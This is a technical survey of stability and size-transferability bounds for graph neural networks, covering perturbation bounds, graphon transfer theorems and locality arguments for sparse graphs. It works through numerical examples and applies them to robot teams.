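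The rest of E mixes the eigenvectors of S with each other, and its size is at most δε. This mixing causes an error in each of the N components of the data. The proof adds the lengths of these errors as if they all pointed in the same direction, and for data of length 1 that sum can be √N times as large as a single error. The √N in the bound comes from this step, and there may be no actual change to the graph that produces it.

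For a GCNN with L layers and F features in each hidden layer, the bound is the filter constant times L·F^(L−1). The theorem assumes that σ never changes faster than its input, which is true of ReLU. The factor L comes from each layer adding its own error. The factor F^(L−1) comes from each feature summing the results of F filters, where the proof again assumes the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. With 64 features, the bound is 128 times the filter constant for two layers and 12,288 times for three.

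### Do the bounds exclude anything?

If two filters never amplify their input, their outputs on inputs of norm 1 differ by at most 2, whatever the graphs. A bound above 2 on this difference therefore adds no information.

In the general case ‖U − V‖ can be as large as 2, so δ can be as large as 8. With δ = 8, N = 100, C = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2 × (1 + 8 × 10) × 0.05 = 8.1. It falls below 2 only if ε is under about 0.012, or under about 0.00125 with 10,000 nodes. The bound is no better for a full network. The network's output has length at most F^(L−1), so the width cancels when the bound is compared with the output's maximum length, but the factor L remains and makes the bound looser.

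This is the worst case for δ. At N = 100 and ε = 0.05, if E shares its eigenvectors with S, then δ = 0 and the bound is 0.1, which is a real guarantee. The bound stays below 2 as long as δ is under 1.9. But δ depends on the change to the graph, so training cannot reduce it, and computing it requires the eigenvectors of the particular E. Gama and colleagues call their bounds loose, and the output changes they measured on the film-rating graph were smaller than the bounds.

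*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (2026) applies the same kind of test to two other designs, counting a bound as informative only if it is tighter than one that ignores the change to the graph. For graph isomorphism networks, which sum the neighbours' data and pass the result through a small neural network, the stability bound is informative only under a condition on the size of the change, the network's depth and the largest number of neighbours any node has. For the original graph attention network, the bound is uninformative however small the change. This result reflects a limit of the available proof, and the network may well be stable.

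Gama and colleagues also give a bound of 2Cε, which does not include N. It requires E/‖E‖ to be within ε of I or −I, so E must be nearly a multiple of the identity matrix. If E is diagonal and ‖E‖ = ε = 0.05, its diagonal entries must all be between 0.0475 and 0.05, or all between −0.05 and −0.0475. Every edge weight must then grow by 9.5% to 10%, or all must shrink by that much.

The paper describes this condition as allowing different nodes to stretch or shrink by different amounts, as long as no graph has both stretching and shrinking. The condition is stricter than that, since entries between 0.01 and 0.05 all stretch the edges and still fail it. Weakening a single edge also fails, because it requires entries of 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. It's hard to think of a robot team in which every radio link strengthens by almost exactly the same proportion.

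Even then, the bound depends on N, because it includes a term 2Cε²√N that the proof treats as negligible. With C = 1 and ε = 0.05, the main term is 0.1 and this term is 0.005√N, which reaches 0.1 at 400 nodes and 0.5 at 10,000 nodes.

### Networks with memory

A GRNN applies its filters again at every time step, so its errors build up. In their paper on gated networks, Ruiz and colleagues prove that after t steps the output changes by at most

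C(1 + δ√N)(t² + 3t)ε,

again ignoring terms of order ε². They assume that none of the three filters amplifies, that the hidden state starts at zero, that the input at each step has length at most 1, and that the nonlinear functions never change faster than their inputs and map zero to zero. C is the largest of the three integral Lipschitz constants.

We can derive the t² by tracking the error in the hidden state. Let D = 2C(1 + δ√N), so that each filter contributes an error of at most Dε per unit of data. The state's length grows by at most 1 per step, so the old state at step t has length at most t − 1. At that step, the filter on the new input adds an error of at most Dε, the filter on the old state adds at most (t − 1)Dε, and the error already in the state carries over. Summing over the steps gives Dε·t(t + 1)/2, and the output filter adds another tDε, which gives the formula above.

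The factor t² + 3t grows from 4 after one step to 130 after ten and 10,300 after a hundred. The output has length at most t, so two outputs can never differ by more than 2t. Even in the best case, with δ = 0, C = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 2t at step 37 and gives no information after that. A controller that updates ten times a second reaches that step in under four seconds. Ruiz and colleagues suggest splitting a long sequence into shorter ones, which limits the growth but erases the network's memory at each break. Their second theorem extends the result to gated networks.

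This theorem assumes that both versions of the network receive the same inputs and that the graph stays fixed over time. A robot's inputs depend on its earlier actions, so a small error in one action changes what the robot measures next. The theorem doesn't cover that feedback. Closed-loop stability does concern it, but that is a different property from the stability in this theorem.

### Other ways to bound the change

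Kenlay and colleagues get rid of δ and √N by normalising S. They give the edge between u and v the weight 1/√((dᵤ + γ)(dᵥ + γ)), where dᵤ is the number of neighbours of u and γ is the weight of a loop that joins each node to itself. The size of S is then 1 for every graph. Replacing S by Ŝ one factor at a time in the product Sᵏ makes k errors, each of size at most ‖E‖, so the filter's output changes by at most

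Σ k|hₖ| · ‖E‖.

There are no eigenvectors in this bound and no leftover terms of order ε².

The bound based on Σ k|hₖ| works well for short, smooth filters but poorly for long, sharp ones. The Chebyshev polynomial 8λ⁴ − 8λ² + 1 stays between −1 and 1 on the range of the eigenvalues. Its steepest slope on that range is 16, and its sum Σ k|hₖ| is 48. With 100 nodes, the older absolute bound of Gama and colleagues has the constant 16(1 + 10δ), which is larger than 48 once δ exceeds 0.2. For the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10, the steepest slope is 100 but the sum is 23,780, because the weights are large with alternating signs and the sum ignores how they cancel. The older bound is then smaller even with δ = 8.

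Its main attraction is that ‖E‖ has a meaning on the graph. Kenlay and colleagues study rewiring, which deletes the edges u–v and u′–v′ and adds u–u′ and v–v′, so that every node keeps the same number of neighbours. Let rᵤ be the number of rewirings at node u, and let mᵤ be the smallest number of neighbours among the nodes that u loses or gains. Then ‖E‖ is at most the largest value, over all nodes, of

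2rᵤ / √((dᵤ + γ)(mᵤ + γ)).

With γ = 1, the bound for a single rewiring among nodes with 100 neighbours is 0.02, however many nodes the graph has. Among nodes with five neighbours, which is closer to a robot team with short-range radios, the bound is 0.33. Rewiring therefore has little effect among well-connected nodes, and it has less effect when spread over the graph than when concentrated on one node. The formula doesn't cover a robot that gains or loses a link, because the number of neighbours then changes. Kenlay and colleagues suspect that their bounds for whole networks are loose too.

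All of these bounds assume worst-case data. In *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Testa, Battiloro and colleagues (2023) bound the expected change in the output when a few edges appear or disappear at random. Their bound depends on which edges change, through the resulting shifts in the Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, average over the data instead and get an exact formula for a single filter. Let G be the difference between the filter's matrices on the two graphs, and let K be the matrix whose entry for nodes i and j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over inputs x. The expected squared change in the output is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of GKGᵀ.

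If one edge in a graph of 100 nodes weakens from 1 to 0.9, the output of the filter with weights (1, 0.5) changes only at the two nodes the edge joins. Each changes by 0.05 times the data at the other. For data of length 1, the change has length at most 0.05, which happens when all the data sits on those two nodes. If the data points in a random direction, the root mean square change is 0.05 × √(2/100), or about 0.007. The root mean square change would be smaller on a larger graph, whereas the general bound grows with √N.

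This explains much of the gap between the bounds and measured changes. But for networks with several layers, Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound, and one of its terms again contains the worst-case size of G. A small average change also doesn't rule out a large one when someone chooses the edges deliberately. They also use their formula to search for the most damaging edges to alter, and the resulting attacks changed the outputs more on average than earlier methods did.

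More recent papers use the constants to guide design. Schmidt and Mateos (2026), in *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation*, study models that generate data on a graph by gradually transforming random or known data. The transformation includes a fixed filter that smooths the data, usually heat diffusion, with h(λ) = −κλ. They look for the filter with the smallest integral Lipschitz constant that still smooths enough. With their smoothness setting of 0.1, heat diffusion needs a constant of about 3.7, while the best polynomial filter needs about 0.75. In their experiments on a synthetic graph of 20 nodes and a brain-scan graph of 360 regions, the redesigned filters generally made the output less sensitive to changes in the graph, and the generated data was about as good as before.

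However, the answer depends on how one measures the change. Schmidt and Mateos note that heat diffusion would already be the best choice under the absolute model. They also accept that the bounds are numerically loose, and value them for identifying the factors that matter. This seems the right way to read the whole family of theorems, since a smaller C does make a filter more stable but the bound is rarely usable as a safety margin. Schmidt and Mateos's formula is C(1 + δ√N)ε, with no 2 in front, because they write the relative change as ½(ES + SE), which doubles ε for the same change. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) extends the GCNN bound to a related kind of generative model.

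### Both graphs must have N nodes

None of these bounds applies directly when the team grows, because each compares two graphs with the same number of nodes. Gama and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave graphs of different sizes to further research.

One could try to get around this by adding an isolated node to the smaller graph, so that both matrices have the same number of rows. Connecting the new node to m others by edges of weight 1 then changes S by a matrix with spectral norm √m. For a robot that joins a team and links to four neighbours, ε is 2. Even with C = 1 and δ = 0, the absolute bound on the filter is 2, which rules nothing out. A tighter bound wouldn't be enough either, because it would compare the new robot's output with what the same robot would do with no neighbours.

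Graphs of different sizes can be close in other senses, but a network may still treat them very differently. In *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions*, Koke, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the energy of small molecules, with one node per atom. They then merged each hydrogen atom into the heavier atom next to it, giving a smaller graph of the same molecule. A network of Kipf and Welling's GCN type, trained on the full graphs, had an average error of 63.6 kcal/mol on full graphs and 136.7 on merged ones. A network trained on the merged graphs also reached 63.6, so those graphs aren't harder in themselves.

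Koke and colleagues trace the failure to the way the GCN layer normalises its edge weights. As a hydrogen atom moves towards its heavy neighbour, the weight of the edge between them grows without limit. The layer normalises each weight by the total weights at its two ends, so the weights between heavy atoms shrink to zero. The network then runs on disconnected pieces, while the merged graph is still connected. This is consistent with the stability theorems, because an edge weight that grows without limit is not a small change to S. Replacing the normalised matrix with e^(−tL), where L is the Laplacian and t a fixed diffusion time, removes the discontinuity.

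Those two graphs at least describe the same molecule, but the graphs of a 50-robot team and a 100-robot team don't describe a common object, so a bound on transfer between them has to assume that one exists.

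## Bounds on moving a trained network to a graph of another size

The usual candidate for such a common object is a graphon, a function W on the unit square with values between 0 and 1 and W(u, v) = W(v, u). Every point between 0 and 1 is a possible node, and W(u, v) is the weight, or the probability, of an edge between nodes at u and v. Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2021), in *Transferability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, prove that if two graphs come from the same graphon, a GCNN with the same weights gives similar outputs on both. Their bound on the difference falls as the graphs grow, but it doesn't reach zero, for a reason related to eigenvalues near zero.

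### Limits and recipes

A graphon W is the limit of a growing sequence of graphs. The frequency of a small pattern in a graph, such as a triangle, is the probability that all its edges are present when a node is picked at random for each corner. If W is 0.4 everywhere, an edge has frequency 0.4 and a triangle has frequency 0.4³ = 0.064. A sequence of graphs converges to W if the frequency of every finite pattern converges to its frequency in W.

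A graphon is also a recipe for making graphs of any size. Take W(u, v) = 1 − |u − v|, which favours edges between nearby points. Ruiz and colleagues consider three ways to make a graph with n nodes from it:

- Fixed grid: the nodes sit at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and the edge between nodes i and j has weight W(uᵢ, uⱼ). With four nodes, the edge between the ones at 0 and 0.75 has weight 0.25.
- Random nodes: the nodes sit at random points between 0 and 1, and the edge weights follow the same rule.
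- Random nodes and random edges: the nodes sit at random points, and each possible edge appears with probability W(uᵢ, uⱼ) and then has weight 1. Nodes at 0 and 0.75 would have an edge a quarter of the time.

Only the last recipe produces unweighted graphs. The other two usually connect every pair of nodes with a weighted edge.

### The same weights on a graph and on its limit

Data on a graphon is a function X(u), with one number for each point between 0 and 1. The sum over neighbours becomes an integral:

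(TX)(v) = ∫ W(u, v) X(u) du.

On a graphon, the operator T replaces the S used on a graph, so a graphon filter is Σ hₖTᵏX, with the same weights hₖ. A graphon neural network alternates these filters with the function σ, as a GCNN does. Since neither network's weights depend on the number of nodes, one set of weights defines a network on the graphon and on every graph that comes from it. The frequency response h(λ) is also the same curve, evaluated at the eigenvalues of T for the graphon and at the graph's eigenvalues for the graph.

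For the sums to approach the integral, we have to divide S by n. Suppose W is 0.4 everywhere and X(u) = u. The average of X is 0.5, so TX is 0.2 at every point, and the filter with weights (1, 0.5) outputs u + 0.1. On a fixed grid of 10 nodes, the data is 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, and each node's weighted sum is 1.8. Dividing by 10 gives 0.18, so the filter adds 0.09 to each node's data. With 100 nodes, it adds 0.099. Without the division, the sum would be 19.8 on 100 nodes, and the outputs would grow without limit as n increases.

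Dividing S by n also lets two graphs of different sizes be exactly equivalent. If each node in the row of three nodes with data (1, 2, 4) is replaced by two copies, each edge becomes four edges, and every node has twice as many neighbours in a graph twice as large. With S/n, the filter gives (1.33, 2.83, 4.33) on the original row and the same values, each appearing twice, on the doubled one. With plain S, the first node's output would rise from 2 to 3.

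Most networks for robots use plain S or some scaling other than S/n. A network trained with plain S on n₁ nodes can still fit the theorem after multiplying each weight hₖ by (n₁/n₂)ᵏ to run it on n₂ nodes, because the filter is then the same function of S/n on both graphs. Each robot in a team would then have to know the team's size.

Ruiz and colleagues compare outputs on graphs of different sizes by turning each output into a step function on the interval from 0 to 1, with one step of equal width per node, in order of position. The distance between two outputs is the root mean square difference between their step functions. For example, the outputs (1, 3) on two nodes and (1, 1, 3, 5) on four nodes agree on the first three quarters of the interval and differ by 2 on the last quarter, so their distance is 1.

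### The theorem, one graph at a time

The proof never compares the two finite graphs directly. It compares each of them with the graphon. The theorem assumes that |h(λ)| < 1 and splits the eigenvalues at a threshold c between 0 and 1. The slope of h may be as large as A where |λ| is at least c, but only a, a smaller number, where |λ| is below c. Let Y be the filter's output on the graphon, and let Yₙ, Wₙ and Xₙ be the step functions for the output, the edges and the data of a graph with n nodes. Then

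‖Yₙ − Y‖ ≤ (A + πB/δ)·‖W − Wₙ‖·‖X‖ + (ac + 2)·‖X − Xₙ‖ + 2ac·‖X‖.

B is the number of the graph's eigenvalues that are at least c in size. The number δ is the smallest gap between one of these and any graphon eigenvalue other than its own counterpart. (The printed theorem has A instead of a in the middle term, but the proof gives a.)

The graph sampling error, (A + πB/δ)·‖W − Wₙ‖·‖X‖, arises because a finite graph only approximates W. Each eigenvalue moves by at most ‖W − Wₙ‖, so the filter response at that eigenvalue changes by at most A times as much. The eigenvectors also rotate, and they rotate further when another eigenvalue is close by, which is why δ is in the denominator. The proof adds up the errors from these rotations for all B eigenvalues as if they all pointed in the same direction.

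The data sampling error, (ac + 2)·‖X − Xₙ‖, arises because the graph has data only at n points. It is zero if X is constant.

The remaining term, 2ac·‖X‖, comes from the eigenvalues near zero and does not depend on n. A graphon has infinitely many eigenvalues, which accumulate at zero. Their squares sum to at most 1, so at most 1/c² of them have absolute value c or more. Among the rest, the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues are so small that the proof can't match an eigenvalue of the graph with its counterpart in the graphon. Instead, it uses the fact that h stays within ac of h(0) between −c and c, so two responses there differ by at most 2ac.

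### Adding the two errors

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outputs of one filter on graphs with n₁ and n₂ nodes. By the triangle inequality,

‖Y₁ − Y₂‖ ≤ ‖Y₁ − Y‖ + ‖Y − Y₂‖.

This bounds the difference between the two graphs without anyone having to calculate Y, or even to know W.

The smaller graph contributes most of the error bound. On fixed grids, both sampling errors are proportional to 1/n, so the bound depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. For a filter trained on 50 nodes, this sum is 0.03 if the filter runs on 100 nodes and 0.0201 if it runs on 10,000. The guarantee improves slightly as the target grows because a larger graph is closer to the limit. Training on a larger graph improves it much more. If the filter is trained on 500 nodes and runs on 10,000, the sum is 0.0021.

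For a GCNN with L layers and F features in each hidden layer, the graph sampling error and the remainder are both multiplied by L·F^(L−1), the same factor as in the stability bounds. The largest possible difference in output is 2F^(L−1), so, as with the stability bounds, the width F doesn't affect whether the bound is informative. For two graphs with random edges, the remainder is 8ac·L·F^(L−1), which exceeds the largest possible difference when ac is above 1/(4L), or 0.125 for two layers.

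### How fast the errors shrink

How fast Wₙ approaches W depends on how the n-node graph is built from W. If the nodes are placed on a fixed grid, ‖W − Wₙ‖ is at most 2A_W/n, where A_W is an upper limit on how steeply W changes. For W(u, v) = 1 − |u − v|, A_W is 1, so the distance is at most 0.02 with 100 nodes.

When nodes are sampled at random, the gaps between them are uneven, and the largest gap determines the error. Ruiz and colleagues account for this by multiplying the fixed-grid rate by a logarithmic factor. At a setting where the bound holds with probability at least 72%, the factor is about 11.5 for 100 nodes and 16 for 1,000. Because the factor grows slowly, the rate is still close to 1/n.

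The bound shrinks more slowly with graph size when the edges are random. The term 2√(log(2n/χ)/n) then replaces part of ‖W − Wₙ‖, where χ is the probability that the bound on the edges fails. With χ = 0.1, the term is 0.55 at 100 nodes, 0.20 at 1,000 and 0.07 at 10,000. Apart from the logarithm, it shrinks like 1/√n, so ten times as many nodes reduce it by only about a factor of three.

Random edges need their own proof because ‖W − Wₙ‖, as the general theorem measures it, doesn't shrink as the graph grows. If W is 0.4 everywhere, each entry of a random graph's matrix is 1 or 0, so it differs from 0.4 by 0.6 or 0.4. The root mean square difference is 0.49 at every size. The largest effect these differences can have on data does shrink, because they mostly cancel when a node averages over many neighbours. The proof for random edges uses this largest effect as its measure instead.

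*Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) gave an earlier version of the theorem, which covered only fixed grids and had a rate of 1/√n. It had no remainder because it assumed that the frequency response is exactly constant below c. But a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so the only finite-length filters that satisfy this assumption are those that do not use the graph. The 2021 theorem includes a remainder, which lets it apply to finite-length filters that do use the graph.

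### A graphon that is 0.4 everywhere

Ruiz and colleagues use the constant graphon as an illustration. Its operator T replaces any data with 0.4 times the data's average, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.4, with a constant eigenvector.

If the edges are random, the adjacency matrix divided by n still has one eigenvalue near 0.4, but the others are not zero. By the semicircle law, a standard result on large random matrices, they lie within about ±2√(0.24/n), where 0.24 = 0.4 × 0.6 is the variance of a single edge. That is ±0.098 for 100 nodes and ±0.031 for 1,000. Without the division, the 100-node graph would have one eigenvalue near 40 and the rest within ±9.8, and the 1,000-node graph would have one near 400 and the rest within ±31.

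The filter with weights (0.5, 0.5) has h(λ) = 0.5 + 0.5λ. On the graphon, it multiplies the average of the data by 0.7 and everything else by 0.5. On 100 random nodes, it multiplies everything else by amounts between 0.451 and 0.549, and on 1,000 nodes by amounts between 0.485 and 0.515. The filter does nearly the same thing on both graphs, and its behavior gets closer to that on the graphon as the graph grows.

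A steeper filter that follows h(λ) = 20λ near zero and levels off just below 1 does much worse. On the graphon, it removes everything except the average. On 1,000 random nodes, it lets through up to 62% of some components that it should remove, and on 100 nodes it lets through nearly all of some. Reducing the maximum to 10% would take about 38,000 nodes.

The theorem's bounds for the gentle filter are far larger than the real error. If the data is 1 at every node, the graphon output is 0.7 everywhere. On a random graph, a node's output is 0.5 plus half the share of nodes it is connected to, and that share varies around 0.4 with a standard deviation of √(0.24/n). With c = 0.1, B is 1 and δ is about 0.4, so A + πB/δ is about 8.4. The bound in the table holds with probability at least 90%.

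| Nodes | Typical gap between graph and graphon output | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.024 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.8 |

Two outputs here can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative at 100 nodes and almost uninformative at 1,000. It does give the right rate, since both columns fall roughly as 1/√n until the remainder dominates. For random edges the remainder is 4ac, which is 0.2 in every row.

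Ruiz and colleagues suggest using the bound to find the smallest training graph that keeps the error within a given limit. On these numbers, someone who did this would train on a graph hundreds or thousands of times larger than necessary. They list checking how tight the bounds are as future work.

Lowering c reduces the remainder but can make the rest of the bound very large. With c = 0.01 and 100 nodes, about 87 of the graph's eigenvalues are larger than c, and the smallest gap δ is about 0.01, so πB/δ is roughly 27,000. With more than about 9,600 nodes, all the small eigenvalues fit inside ±0.01, and B returns to 1. So for this graphon, the whole bound goes to zero if c shrinks slowly enough as the graph grows. An earlier result cited by Ruiz and colleagues proves, without giving a rate, that for any filter with bounded slope, the difference between outputs on two graphs that converge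 to the same graphon goes to zero as both graphs grow. The remainder therefore comes from holding c fixed, and the actual error has no such lower limit.

### Two conditions on the same filter

The stability theorems for relative changes require integral Lipschitz filters, whose response may be very steep near zero but must be almost flat at large eigenvalues. The transfer theorem requires roughly the reverse, with a gentle slope near zero and fewer restrictions above c. A filter must meet both conditions to have both guarantees.

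They differ because they deal with different disturbances. Strengthening every edge by the same percentage moves the large eigenvalues furthest. Random sampling can move any eigenvalue by a similar amount, up to about 0.098 with 100 nodes in the example above. A shift of that size is modest for an eigenvalue at 0.4 but large near zero, where many eigenvalues lie within an interval of that width.

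A filter can satisfy both conditions, but it loses some of its ability to distinguish eigenvalues. Consider a response that is 0 up to λ = 0.1, rises in a straight line to 1 at λ = 0.4 and stays there. It has no slope near zero and is integral Lipschitz with C = 1.33. It can separate 0.4 from 0, but it treats all eigenvalues below 0.1 alike and all those above 0.4 alike, so it can't perform a task that depends on differences within either group. A polynomial can only approximate this shape, which is why a is small rather than zero in practice. A filter with a small slope everywhere also satisfies both conditions, because the eigenvalues of S/n lie between −1 and 1, but it can barely separate any eigenvalues.

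Ruiz and colleagues conjecture that the nonlinear function σ eases this trade-off for transfer. The argument is the same as for stability, except that σ has to move data away from eigenvalue 0 instead of towards it. In the constant graphon, suppose half the nodes hold 1 and the other half hold −1. The average is 0, so all of this data is at eigenvalue 0. ReLU turns the values into 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so part of the data is now at eigenvalue 0.4, where the next layer's filters can treat it differently. ReLU doesn't always help, though. If the two halves swap values, the average after ReLU is again 0.5, so the original and swapped inputs still differ only at eigenvalue 0.

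### What the theorem takes for granted

The graphs must be dense, meaning a node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the graph. In the constant example, a node has about 40 neighbours out of 100 and about 400 out of 1,000. A robot with a fixed radio range gains no neighbours when the team grows by spreading over more ground. S/n then shrinks towards zero, so the neighbours eventually have almost no effect on the filter's output. Ruiz and colleagues say that the communication graphs in their flocking test clearly don't come from a graphon, even though the networks transferred there.

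Both graphs must also come from the same graphon. This assumption is easiest to defend when the training graph is a random part of the target graph. In the film-rating test, a random selection of films is a fair sample of the graphon that describes the full set, and no one needs to specify that graphon. The assumption is much harder to defend for a robot team that trains in a tight cluster and then works in a long line.

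W and X must be smooth. A graphon with two communities, in which nodes have an edge with probability 0.8 inside a community and 0.2 across, jumps at the border and so fails the condition. The 2020 paper uses a community graphon with these probabilities as its illustration. A fixed grid whose cells line up with the communities copies W exactly despite the jump, but the stated rates no longer follow from the theorem. The smoothness of X may matter more for robots. If each robot starts with its own random velocity, robots at neighbouring points of the graphon have unrelated data, and no smooth X describes them.

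The theorem also compares outputs only with each other, so it doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Suppose the task is to report each node's number of neighbours in hundreds, and the graphs come from the constant graphon. On 100 nodes the right answer is about 0.4. The filter with weights (0, 1) outputs this, because applying S/n to data of 1 gives the share of nodes that are neighbours. On 1,000 nodes the filter still outputs about 0.4, as the theorem guarantees, but the right answer is about 4. Good performance carries over only if the right answers on both graphs are samples of the same function on the graphon.

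### Training on graphs that grow

Even when the right answers come from one function, the transfer theorem applies to fixed weights and doesn't establish whether the best weights for a small graph are close to the best weights for a large one. Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021) study this question in *Learning by Transference* by treating the graphon network as the model to train. They can't calculate its training steps directly because the graphon W is unknown, so they use steps calculated on sampled graphs instead and increase the graph size during training.

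The algorithm starts training on a small graph sampled from the graphon. After each pass through the training data, it samples a new, larger graph and continues with the same weights. This can work because early in training the weights are far from good and the gradient (the direction and size of the best small change to the weights) is large, so a rough estimate of it is enough. Near the end the gradient is small, and the error from using a small graph could exceed it.

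The expected gap between the gradient on a sampled graph with n nodes and the gradient on the graphon is at most γc plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Here γ depends on the network's layers, features and filter length, and γc is the remainder from eigenvalues near zero in the transfer theorem. If the gap is smaller than the gradient on the graphon, a small enough step on the sampled graph lowers the expected error on the graphon. When γc is negligible, keeping the gap below a gradient half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many nodes.

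Cerviño and colleagues then prove that, if the graph grows fast enough, the gradient on the graphon falls to about γc + ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. They say this means training ends up near a solution, but a small gradient shows only that no small change to the weights helps much, which can also be true of weights far from the best. Their conclusion describes the result in these weaker terms. The growth condition also depends on the graphon's gradient, which is unknown in practice, so anyone who uses the method has to choose a growth schedule by trial and error.

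In one test on simulated flocking, a network learned to copy a central controller. Training started with 10 or 20 agents and added 10 per pass. Once it reached 100 agents, the network did about as well as one trained on 100 agents for the same number of passes. When training added fewer agents per pass, the network matched one trained for 30 passes at full size. For a dense graph, where applying S once takes about n² multiplications, ten passes at 10, 20, …, 100 nodes need 39% of the computation of ten passes at 100.

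This is decent evidence that the method saves computation. It doesn't test the theorem, because the agents were linked only within two metres of each other and started with random velocities, so neither the graphs nor the data met the theorem's conditions. It also isn't evidence of size generalisation, since the final training graphs were as large as the target graph.

### A network with weights that nobody trains

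*Transferability of Graph Neural Networks using Graphon and Sampling Theories* (Neuman and Bramburger, 2023) constructs a two-layer network without training. Its weights are the values of the target function at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The target must be a sum of finitely many sine and cosine waves, so a finite number of samples determines it completely. Each node's input is its position, and the network uses the graph's edges to estimate the target's value there. The network can be used on another graph by replacing the adjacency matrix and keeping the weights.

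For an error of about 0.1, the construction needs 26 weights and a graph of at least about 2,150 nodes. It covers roughly 1,780 of those nodes, excluding those near the two ends of the interval. The error falls as the number of weights and nodes rises, with no remainder from small eigenvalues. Unlike the transfer theorem, which limits only the distance between two outputs, this result also limits the distance from the right answer.

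The gain comes from the much narrower task of reproducing one known function from samples, which is closer to interpolation than to learning how agents should respond to their neighbours. The network also divides by the average of W around each node, so the user must know or estimate the graphon.

For random edges, the theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the error is small, but that limit also depends on a constant that Neuman and Bramburger don't specify. With an error of 0.1 and 2,150 nodes, the limit is above zero only if the constant exceeds about 1,000. If it doesn't, the graph has to be far larger before the theorem guarantees anything about random edges.

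## Sparse graphs, unseen neighbourhoods and proofs that transfer can fail

A robot team that spreads over more ground as it grows doesn't meet the density condition of the graphon theorem, because each robot keeps about the same number of neighbours. If each has about six, edges join 6% of all pairs in a team of 100 but only 0.06% in a team of 10,000. A graphon records that share, so these graphs converge to the graphon that is zero everywhere. Roddenberry, Gama and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Local Distributions in Graph Signal Processing* that the same happens to any growing sequence of graphs in which no node has more than some fixed number of neighbours.

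Graphs can converge to the zero graphon even when the number of neighbours per node grows. In a hypercube graph, each node has 10 neighbours when there are 1,024 nodes and 20 when there are about a million. Le and Jegelka (2023), in *Limits, approximation and size transferability for GNNs on sparse graphs via graphops*, note that hypercubes end up indistinguishable from a graph without edges. Graphs sampled from the zero graphon have no edges, so the graphon theorem gives no information about any of these cases.

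### Transfer between graphs with the same neighbourhoods

A different argument works for sparse graphs without needing a limit, and it relies on graph filters being local. Roddenberry and colleagues show that if you cut out the part of a graph within K steps of a node and run the same K-step filter on that piece alone, the node's output doesn't change. So if two nodes in different graphs have identical K-step neighbourhoods with identical data, the filter gives them the same output, even if the rest of the graphs differ.

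Permutation equivariance is a special case, in which the relabelling pairs each node with one that has an identical neighbourhood. In general, the pairing doesn't have to be one-to-one, so the two graphs can have different sizes. A GCNN with L layers of K-step filters reaches LK steps from each node, so the paired neighbourhoods have to match out to that distance, or one step further if the matrix divides each edge by the numbers of neighbours at its two ends.

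The ring is the clearest example. On a ring of more than 2K nodes, the nodes within K steps of any node form a row of 2K + 1 different nodes. With K = 2 that is a row of five, whether the ring has 5 nodes or 5,000. If the data at each node is drawn independently from one distribution, and the right answer at a node depends only on those five values, the expected error per node is the same on both rings for any weights. On a ring of four, two steps left and two steps right lead to the same node, so training on that ring never includes a case where the two positions hold different values.

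The condition on the right answer matters. If the task is to report the largest value on the ring, a two-step filter may work acceptably on five nodes but will fail on 5,000.

Most graphs also have borders. In a 5 × 5 grid, only the centre node has a complete two-step neighbourhood of 12 other nodes. Such nodes make up 4% of that grid, 36% of a 10 × 10 grid and 85% of a 50 × 50 grid. A filter that is bad at complete neighbourhoods could therefore have a low average error on 5 × 5 grids and a much higher one on 50 × 50 grids, where those neighbourhoods are 21 times as common. Training on 10 × 10 grids is much safer, because no type of neighbourhood is more than 2.4 times as common on the 50 × 50 grid as on the 10 × 10 one. If the data follows the same distribution on both, the average error can grow by at most that factor.

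Roddenberry and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for any quantity that averages a local score between 0 and 1 over the nodes. They pair up the nodes of two graphs as well as possible. Each pair with differently shaped neighbourhoods adds at most 1 to the total, and each pair with neighbourhoods of the same shape adds an amount proportional to the difference in their data. If we ignore the data, the bound is 0.49 between the 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 grids and 0.075 between the 50 × 50 and 100 × 100 grids.

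Le and Jegelka object that the bound treats all differences in shape alike. Under the bound, a node with six neighbours differs as much from one with seven as from one with a hundred. When robots stand at random positions, a two-step neighbourhood might contain 20 of them, and two such neighbourhoods hardly ever match exactly. The bound would therefore be close to 1 even for two teams of the same size.

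Feedback enlarges the neighbourhood that affects each robot. If a robot's action depends on robots within K steps, and their positions depend on earlier actions, then after T rounds its state can depend on robots KT steps away. Schmidt and Cui (2026), in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, study large teams whose members act on the states of their immediate neighbours. They prove that the best average reward over the remaining rounds depends only on how common each type of neighbourhood is, where the neighbourhood's radius in steps equals the number of rounds left. Two teams of different sizes with the same mix of neighbourhoods can therefore achieve the same best average reward.

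But with 100 rounds to go, that neighbourhood is often the whole team. Schmidt and Cui also show that a rule limited to k steps loses at most a constant times λᵏ in reward, where λ depends on the largest number of neighbours and on how strongly agents affect each other. If λ is 0.5, a rule limited to ten steps loses at most about a thousandth of the constant. If λ is above 1, as it can be when a small disturbance spreads through the whole team, the bound is useless.

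### When larger graphs contain new neighbourhoods

In the random graphs with edge probability 0.4, the number of neighbours grows from about 40 at 100 nodes to about 400 at 1,000. Nearly every node has between 25 and 55 neighbours in the smaller graph and between 350 and 450 in the larger one. If the data is 1 at every node, a network that sums over neighbours trains on sums around 40 and then has to handle sums around 400.

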